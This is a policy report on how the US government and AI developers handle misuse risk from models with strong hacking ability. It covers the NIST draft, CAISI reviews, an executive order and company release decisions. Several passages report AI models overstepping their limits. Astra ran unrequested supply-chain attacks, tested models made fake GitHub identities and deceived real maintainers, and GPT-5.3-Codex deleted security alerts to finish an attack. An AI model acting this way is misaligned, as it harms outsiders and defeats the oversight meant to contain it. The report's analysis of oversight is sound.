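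If a planned release looks too risky, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests adding safeguards, taking more time to improve the risk estimate, or limiting the release. It also recommends a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning how to use the model and bypass its safeguards after release. The margin should be larger when the possible harm is more severe or the estimate is less certain. For open-weight models, it suggests offering access through the developer's own servers first.

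The draft never defines "adequately". It asks developers to record why they think the risk falls within their own risk tolerance, which may reflect their legal obligations. They should plan how they will make the decision, but they may revise their safeguards when their tolerance changes. The institute gives an increase in expected benefits as one reason it might change, so a company that stands to earn more from a model could accept more risk from it.

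The Center for AI Policy, a US advocacy group, asked for firmer guidance in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), listing risk thresholds first among five requested changes. The best argument for leaving thresholds out is that a numerical limit could give a false sense of precision, since the institute itself warns that test results may not carry over to the real world and that safeguards are often brittle. That is a good reason to avoid a single number, but a weaker reason to let the company that profits from a release also decide what counts as acceptable.

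### The appendix on hacking

Appendix E applies the objectives to cyber attacks. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends grouping attackers by motive and skill, because a criminal gang and a state intelligence service would use the same model differently. It then distinguishes three ways a model could increase harm:

- Automation lets each attacker attempt more attacks.
- Attainment makes each attempt more likely to succeed.
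- Accessibility lets more people attempt attacks at all.

To estimate the increase, a developer starts with the harm that a type of attack causes now. Suppose a model takes over work that fills 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, the model adds 25% to the existing harm. The institute acknowledges that this is a simplification, since the extra targets may be harder to break into, or quicker attacks may attract more attackers.

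This calculation also becomes less useful as models improve. By the same arithmetic, automating 90% of the work allows ten times as many attacks, and automating all of it allows an infinite number. If a model can carry out a whole attack alone, something other than working time must limit the number of attacks, such as the price of computation or the number of poorly defended networks. For rare disasters, the institute suggests instead multiplying the damage by how much the model raises their probability.

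The advice on testing is more practical. Developers should give the model the tools a human expert would use, and refine its prompts on practice tasks separate from the final test. They should also consider how much an attacker would spend and how reliable the model has to be, since an attacker can try a web application many times but may get only one chance against a closely monitored server. Scores on hacking puzzles are mainly useful for comparison. If a new model does worse on them than models already on the market, it is probably not much better at finding real flaws.

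NIST acknowledges that safeguards have limits. An attacker looking for flaws can pose as a programmer trying to fix them, or split an attack into requests that each look innocent. NIST therefore suggests that developers monitor accounts over time and release very capable models to verified defenders first. Early release to defenders also has limits, because organisations are slow to install updates and many old systems can no longer receive them.

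### An exploit-writing model as an example

Imagine that a developer expects its next model to write working exploits for common business software. If it followed the guidance closely, it would do roughly the following:

| Stage | Evidence the developer gathers | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | How attackers have misused similar models; who would want working exploits, and for what | Which attackers and attacks to plan for |
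| Estimating harm | What each kind of attack costs now; what existing tools and models can already do | How to value harms that have no price, such as damage to national security |
| Protecting the weights | Results of attempts to break into its own systems | Whether its security is good enough to continue |
| Testing ability | Attempts to exploit real software and simulated networks without safeguards; comparisons with experts and other models | When it has tested enough |
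| Testing safeguards | Whether a skilled red team can get a working exploit from the finished product | Whether that team is a fair stand-in for real attackers |
| Choosing a release | Residual risk from a limited release and from a public one | How much risk to accept, and how large a margin to leave |
| After release | Misuse of the model, and new ways of getting more out of it | When to widen access or withdraw it |

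In an example with invented numbers, the tests suggest that criminal groups with the model would attempt 25% more attacks and succeed 20% more often, producing 1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5 times as many successful attacks. If safeguards prevent 90% of that 50% increase, a 5% increase remains. For a type of crime that costs $10 billion a year, that is another $500 million in damage a year.

One developer might release this model to everyone because it expects the model to save defenders more than $500 million. Another might give it only to vetted defenders, because the red team behind the 90% figure had two weeks and criminals will have years. Both could follow every practice in the draft, since NIST asks developers to explain their decisions but doesn't specify what to decide.

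### A draft that NIST has not finished

NIST does not appear to have finalised or replaced AI 800-1. It invited comments on the second draft until 15 March 2025, according to its *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert's entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, ends with the close of that consultation. NIST has published later documents in the same series, including AI 800-3 on the statistics of model evaluation.

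NIST doesn't seem to have explained the delay, but politics may have contributed. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the orders behind the draft, five days after NIST published the second version. The administration later dropped "safety" from the institute's name, and in May 2026 NIST did the same with the name of its consortium of outside organisations, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

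CAISI is still working on methods for testing dangerous abilities. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the body's newest name, lists its tasks as guidelines, voluntary standards, evaluations and voluntary agreements with developers. On 24 November 2026 the body asked for comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability that people gain from a model, so the draft overlaps with the measurement part of AI 800-1. A guide to measuring uplift would not settle how much uplift should stop a release.

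### The Cyber AI Profile and the control overlays

Two other NIST projects are easy to confuse with AI 800-1 because they also concern AI and hacking. Both mainly help organisations protect themselves.

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Cyber AI Profile, adapts the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It has three focus areas, which the law firm blog Inside Privacy explains with examples. "Secure" covers protecting the AI systems an organisation uses, such as one that balances the load on a power grid. "Defend" covers using AI for defence, for instance to detect intruders. "Thwart" covers withstanding attackers who use AI, and includes training staff to recognise deepfakes. A hospital could use the Profile to prepare for criminals with an exploit-writing model, but it wouldn't help that model's developer decide whether to release it.

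NIST published the Profile as a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. In May, a NIST manager expected the next version "sometime this summer", according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). NIST held working sessions in the spring and has renamed the project, according to NCCoE's *Cyber SI Profile*. No later draft seems to have appeared by early December. A workshop report of 3 August, listed in NIST's *Search Publications*, was still about the preliminary draft.

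The control overlays adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security measures, to particular uses of AI. They are also unfinished and draw partly on the draft of AI 800-1, according to ExecutiveGov. They could help a developer assess how easily someone could steal a model, which is one part of a release decision, because AI 800-1 refers developers to SP 800-53 for that assessment.

### How voluntary guidance can acquire legal force

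NIST can't punish anyone for ignoring its guidance, but others can attach consequences to it.

A 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which remains voluntary for most companies. The government can also influence AI developers as a buyer. According to NIST, CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support the evaluation of models during procurement. A developer that wants federal customers has to take such evaluations seriously, but it could do badly in one and still sell the model to everyone else.

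Contracts can turn NIST's recommendations into obligations. US defence contracts require companies that handle certain sensitive information to follow a NIST security standard, SP 800-171. In May 2025 Raytheon and Nightwing, which had bought one of Raytheon's businesses, agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle government claims that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements in its defence contracts. The settlement did not establish liability.

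Something similar could happen in banking. Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* describes how a partnership led by the US Treasury turned the AI Risk Management Framework into 230 controls for financial firms in February 2026. The controls are voluntary, but one covers how a firm chooses and contracts with outside AI suppliers, so banks that adopt it could demand more from developers than any regulator does.

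Some state laws give legal protection to companies that follow NIST's guidance. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a business a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised standard such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A Texas law in force since January 2026 protects a company that discovers its own violation through internal review if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a comparable framework. California's law on frontier models requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards, but it does not make NIST's guidance compulsory.

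Courts could also use the guidance to judge whether a company took reasonable care. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that regulators and plaintiffs may treat the Cyber AI Profile as a benchmark, even though it is a nonbinding draft. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026) says only that customers, investors and regulators tend to regard companies that follow NIST as more responsible. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios that could have warned them of a storm, although few tugs had them.

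The draft of AI 800-1 leaves the acceptable level of risk to the developer. No court appears to have judged a frontier developer against the draft, but it would help a plaintiff most against one that had skipped the work, for example by releasing an exploit-writing model without testing its safeguards. It would help much less against a developer that did all the tests, wrote down its reasons and accepted a risk that most people would have refused. The same would be true if Congress made every practice in the draft compulsory.

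## What does government testing before release amount to?

NIST's draft guidance leaves each developer to judge its own evidence. Officials in the United States and Britain can check some of that evidence, because they now test many leading models before release. But developers take part by choice, and neither country's testers can forbid a release. How much the testing achieves depends on who learns the results and what other pressure the government can apply.

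### CAISI's agreements with five developers

CAISI, the testing body within NIST, announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. It has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

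The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after public release. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so testers can see a model's full ability. Experts from other agencies can join, and some testing can take place in classified settings, where evaluators could presumably use secret knowledge of real attacks.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Their effect is hard to judge because NIST did not list the models, separate hacking tests from other tests or identify a release that changed because of the results. NIST wrote that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI can point out a weak safeguard and the developer can decide whether to fix it. NIST did not describe any power for CAISI to delay a release if the developer chooses not to fix the safeguard.

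The public learns little about this work. The earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). CAISI published reports on some models, but in June 2026 administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, told it to pause the reports while the officials carried out a new executive order. The Wall Street Journal reported the pause and Cairncross's role, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

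CAISI does not appear to have published its own assessment of a leading American model since June. The results of its July test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI are public, however, and in October CAISI helped write the ten practices for incidents with AI agents that National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out.

CAISI is also small and unstable. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted only days in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials said CAISI was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could soften its findings, while others hope that closer ties to the president would bring it more money and influence.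 Outsiders will struggle to tell which is happening as long as CAISI keeps its reports private.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order behind the pause is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Its full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, on releasing models, sets up a process with four parts:

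1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects US military networks, consults other officials and determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to each model or does both.
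3. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", as the Congressional Research Service reports. Many news reports misstate this timing. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), for example, places the 30 days before a model's public release.

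The two readings can give very different dates. Suppose a developer plans to release a model to partner banks and power companies on 1 March 2027 and to the public on 1 May. On the common reading, government access would begin on 1 April at the earliest, a month after the partners got the model. Under the order's wording, it could begin on 30 January and would end before the partners got the model. The earlier date is more useful because the model's hacking ability first leaves the developer's control when partners get access. If a developer skips the partner stage, the two readings give about the same dates.

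The early date also has a drawback. A developer may change both the model and its safeguards between the release to partners and the release to the public, but Section 3 does not provide for a second review in that time. The benchmark measures what a model can do, and nothing in the section requires anyone to test the safeguards that will limit what ordinary customers can do with it. Those safeguards may matter more than the benchmark score for a public release.

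"Up to" also makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that offered three days would still comply with the order. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign in May, allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, says that the text otherwise hardly changed, and that Trump's remarks about the earlier draft had suggested a much larger concession.

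Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests on a finished model, since the fastest successful attack on UK AISI's hardest network took about five hours. But thirty days may be too short to build a new test for an ability that nobody expected. The Congressional Research Service says the order could miss a risk if the review is too short, if developers decline to take part, or if the definition of covered models is too narrow.

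Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration gave up little by including this disclaimer. As Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a new law or an existing statutory power, and the order invokes no such power.

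The disclaimer also covers only "this section", so it does not limit the government's powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Section 3 does not set out what should happen if officials dislike a test's results, but developers now know that officials have other options.

### A framework that only some companies can read

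Section 3 gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, which sets detailed rules for these reviews. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, and the agencies finished on time, according to a White House official cited in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August the White House went through the framework with a group of companies, which according to Forlini included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms.

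Three sources told Axios that the White House did not plan to show the framework to anyone else (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*). It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). No public version seems to have appeared since.

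The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. When Axios raised this, the White House official replied that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official added that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than the three that had commented on the draft.

The benchmark can reasonably be kept secret, because a developer that knew the tests could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. These reasons apply much less to the rules on who reviews a model, how long the review lasts, and how officials choose the partners who see the model first.

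Some of those rules have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gathered these details from press reports and a source familiar with the August briefing:

- The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition.
- Developers should submit a version that is nearly ready to launch, rather than one from early in training.
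- Officials from across the administration do the review, with no single agency in charge.
- The model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the developer's own employees may face limits on using it.

The last rule could matter a good deal because the review would restrict use inside the company as well as release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, without any release.

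Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, and smaller developers disagree about whether this helps them. Some expect to catch up faster because they will face fewer obstacles. Others fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the framework published.

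Leaving open models out of the framework is odd from a security standpoint, because nobody can take back published weights. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* argues that a review should consider how a developer releases a model, including whether it publishes the weights, as well as what the model can do. Still, adding open models might not achieve much. The ones that worry US officials most come from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which have little reason to volunteer for an NSA review, so the change would mainly affect American developers.

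People who want very different policies criticised the secrecy. ARI, which favours enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only tech companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to do the testing. She was still reworking her bill on frontier AI at the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

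### Which models has the US government reviewed?

GPT-6 Astra appears to be the only model whose developer has publicly confirmed a government review since the framework was ready. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, Sam Altman acknowledged that the review was not mandatory, "but we of course did it". He called the process productive. The public does not know how long the review lasted, what officials found or whether the NSA director designated Astra a covered model. OpenAI's Critical rating makes a designation likely, but the NSA's threshold is secret and could be based on different criteria.

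The government had worked with developers on several other models before the framework existed:

| Model | What the government did | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Restricted both, then worked with Anthropic on stronger security before they returned | June, before the framework |
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | Asked OpenAI to begin with a limited preview | June and July, before the framework |
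| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google) | Received access ahead of release | July, before the framework |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Reviewed the model before release | August or early September, after the framework |

The release of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that a voluntary review can change a company's plans. OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it gave the model only to a small group of partners and shared their names with officials. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report by The Information relayed in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026). The wider release came on 9 July, 13 days later than planned.

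The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that such reviews are voluntary in name only. OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, so it knew what might happen if it refused. The think tank accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Its main concern is that officials acting in secret could favour a friendly company or punish a critic, and no court would review the decision.

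The GPT-5.6 case shows that officials can delay a release just by asking. It is less certain that OpenAI agreed out of fear, because it also had reasons to keep the government's goodwill and may have thought a short delay was sensible. Calling the system "licensing" makes it sound more orderly than it is. Developers don't have the protections that licence applicants normally have, which are known criteria, a decision and a right to appeal. The public also has no assurance that officials will act on a dangerous result.

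### UK AISI's tests and its report on Astra

UK AISI is not a regulator, so it too depends on developers' cooperation. But its budget is roughly $80 million a year, about eight times CAISI's, according to the Associated Press' figures, and it regularly publishes results for named models. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) calls CAISI a "bit player" and describes UK AISI as far larger and more powerful.

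In August, OpenAI promised to ask government agencies and independent organisations to evaluate Astra's hacking ability before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). AISI tested a pre-release version and published a report on 28 September, which The Next Web covered in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that the targets rely on. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were outside its assignment. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

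The attacks and targets were simulated, and OpenAI's cyber classifiers were off, so the figures do not show how often Astra would do this for an ordinary customer. They are still worrying because they suggest that Astra might attack outsiders when its user has asked for something else, whereas a high score on a hacking test shows what a model could do for an attacker. A safeguard that only screens customers' requests could miss such attacks.

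OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with wider access to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AISI published its report 25 days after the release began, and its results for Astra on the Zero Energy range 89 days after, on 1 December. The testing may have been early enough to help OpenAI, but the public report was too late for a company deciding in September whether to let Astra work inside its network.

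AISI may have told OpenAI what it found before the release. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes stronger protections against harmful hacking, whether caused by a user or by the model itself, and OpenAI monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. Those measures address the kind of behaviour AISI reported, but it is unclear whether AISI's results prompted them. Testers may also have good reasons to publish late, such as giving a developer time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it.

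Testing can do harm. Nolan reported that AISI disclosed in August that models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its hacking evaluations in July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive messages to the people who maintain real software. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and turned off key safeguards. It is now building tighter network controls and real-time monitoring. Evaluators have to take some of this risk to see a model's full ability, so a government that asks for unrestricted models needs containment at least as good as a developer's.

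### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day after AISI's report, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The document fills one page. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and the risk that a model will break into systems when nobody intended it to.
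2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the auditors' reports.

None of these layers gives government testers a role or makes a release depend on a test result. The companies also choose their own auditors. Sanger reads the accord as a commitment to embed outside experts who can raise an alarm, which would go further than the pledge President Biden obtained from many of the same firms in 2023. National Law Review's summary describes a weaker commitment, which a company could meet by hiring an auditor for a short project.

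Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no agency to supervise it, and the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes that the accord is 308 words long, sets no deadlines and uses "should" throughout. It argues that the signatories already did most of what the accord describes and had publicly demanded stricter rules earlier that month. It also suggests a commercial motive. The accord says its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations", and smaller rivals would then have to pay for auditors and committees that the largest companies already have. That concern is plausible, but independent audits could still be worth the expense for any developer whose model can break into hardened networks.

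The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public, could provide enforcement. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, suggests that the agency might be able to punish developers that break public promises. The FTC would have a much stronger case against a company that falsely claimed to have an outside auditor than against one that misled no one but released a model after its auditor found serious problems and its board read the report.

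## What have companies done with their most capable hacking models?

Developers kept control of release decisions under both the government reviews and the White House Accord. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic usually released their strong hacking models in some form but limited the full abilities to users they had vetted. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public entirely, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned release.

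Most of the detail comes from system cards, the long reports on tests and safeguards that the two companies publish with their major models. These are useful because they include failures and weaknesses as well as successes. But each company is describing its own product and decides what to include, so outside testers' results deserve more weight where they differ from the company's.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first "High" rating

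On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that it treated as High for hacking under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out. Sam Altman left out that doubt when he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted.

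OpenAI had studied past cyber attacks that did severe harm, and concluded that every one of them required three skills. The attackers had to find advanced exploits, run a whole attack towards a goal, and work consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid notice. OpenAI matched each skill with a test:

- For finding exploits, it used capture-the-flag puzzles of professional difficulty. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
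- For consistency, it used CVE-Bench, in which a model attacks web applications with real flaws and cannot see their source code. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time and its predecessor 87%.
- For whole attacks, it used 15 scenarios on simulated networks, and counted a scenario as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 and its predecessor eight.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's warning thresholds on all three hacking evaluations. It improved substantially on the simulated networks but not on CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the gain was about three more successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be luck. Yet OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of High on consistency, which CVE-Bench is meant to test.

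Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, got mixed results. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of its network attack challenges, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the general-purpose GPT-5.2 had solved all of them. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of multistage attacks under realistic constraints. OpenAI wrote that a model could do very well on all three of OpenAI's own tests without reaching the High capability level, so its High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex was a precaution.

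In one scenario, the model set off so many alarms that the simulated network stopped it from finishing the attack. It then found a key in a log file, used the key to delete the alerts, and completed the attack. The testers had not planned that route, and the model failed the scenario after they closed it. But a real network may well have a similar mistake that nobody has fixed.

OpenAI placed light restrictions on GPT-5.3-Codex, and any paying customer who logged in got its hacking abilities by default. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex as faster coding agent* (Tarre, 2026) reports that customers with paid ChatGPT plans could use the model wherever OpenAI offered its Codex programming tool, while OpenAI was still working on access for outside developers' software.

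OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitored conversations with a two-stage system, and gave strikes to accounts that kept asking for dangerous help. It could also send suspicious requests to the older GPT-5.2, as it explains in *Cyber Safety*. Users who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep access to the model's advanced abilities. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that these measures reduced the risk enough for release.

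### Trusted Access for Cyber

The identity check was part of a new programme, Trusted Access, which OpenAI announced the same day in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Because defenders and attackers often make the same requests, the programme also considers who is asking.

Individuals who verified their identity could continue with risky but legitimate work. Security teams that wanted more capable or less restricted models could apply to an invitation-only part of the programme. Members still could not use the models to steal data, create or deploy malicious software, or test systems without permission. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

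OpenAI's other reason was that many providers would soon offer similar abilities, including in open-weight models, so defenders should start using them early. This is a reasonable argument for giving defenders access, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest in making it because it sells that access.

In the spring, OpenAI added further tiers to the programme and was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained further for security work. This model refuses fewer legitimate security requests and can analyse a compiled program without its source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

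OpenAI then offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to a smaller set of highly verified defenders. From 1 June, approved users had to use phishing-resistant logins, according to Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch*. This guards against criminals who cannot pass an identity check and try to steal the account of someone who has. Vetting probably stops casual criminals fairly well, but it is a weaker defence against a government that can place its own people in a real security firm.

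### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic was much more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview. Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable, so before letting staff use it widely, the company held a 24-hour review to check that it would not damage Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic had never held such a review before. Staff got access on 24 February 2026, and tests then showed a large jump in hacking ability.

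Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes several of these tests. Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles from a public benchmark in all ten attempts at each, so the benchmark could no longer measure its ability. A better test used flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser. Anthropic gave the model 50 groups of crashes, with five attempts at each, and asked it to turn a crash into an exploit that ran code of its own. Mythos Preview did this very reliably, whereas the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had earlier succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts.

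That result is less dramatic because nearly every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla has since fixed. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, which confines web-page code even after an exploit works, so the model had not taken over a complete browser.

The evidence from other software is stronger. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to go from an ordinary user account to complete control of a machine. The maintainers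 had fixed all of these flaws before Anthropic published them.

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not offer Mythos Preview to the public. Instead, it gave access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. All of them could use the model only for cybersecurity.

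Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic could therefore still earn revenue from the model while restricting access, though presumably much less than it would have with more customers.

Safeguards within the programme were looser than those ordinary customers would get. Classifiers flagged three kinds of use for monitoring: work that is almost always malicious, such as writing computer worms; risky work with some good uses, such as writing exploits; and common security work that could still do harm. They blocked none of these uses, because blocking them would have hindered the partners' defensive work. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its choice of partners to prevent misuse.

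Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. A footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and the company's assessment under that policy concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The policy has no threshold for hacking, so no one could have predicted the decision from the policy alone. Anthropic said it restricted the model because its hacking skills would help defenders but could also speed up attacks if everyone had them.

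Anthropic did not plan to ever make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted to release models of similar ability once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

#### Who got access, and who did not

On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in over 15 countries to the project, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

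By then the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, and that it needed to shift its support towards those tasks.

It also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would probably need the most advanced tools. The programme's two hundred partners are at most 0.2% of that number. This percentage understates the programme's reach, because a repair by Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects many other organisations. But a repair to Linux does little for a hospital with badly configured machines, and before June the hospital had almost no chance of using the model to check its own network.

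### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 divide one model

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners, beginning with Project Glasswing, with the relevant safeguards removed. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers meant to detect cybersecurity, biology and chemistry content, attempts at distillation, and work on building rival frontier models.

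When a classifier detects one of these subjects, such as a request for an exploit, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 responds instead of Fable 5. Fable 5 handles other requests, such as writing accounting software, at its full ability. Fable 5 therefore scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on exploit development, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview.

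This design is cleverer than a simple refusal. As long as the classifiers work, the public gets no more hacking help than an existing public model provides, so the marginal risk from misuse, in NIST's terms, is small. The company can also sell the new model for all its other uses.

Fable 5's classifiers divert cybersecurity work in general, including work by defenders. They are probably strong partly because they do not have to be precise. This may help explain why Anthropic released the model after writing on 2 June that releasing Mythos-level abilities generally would need highly robust safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. That statement referred to safeguards precise enough to allow defensive hacking while blocking attacks.

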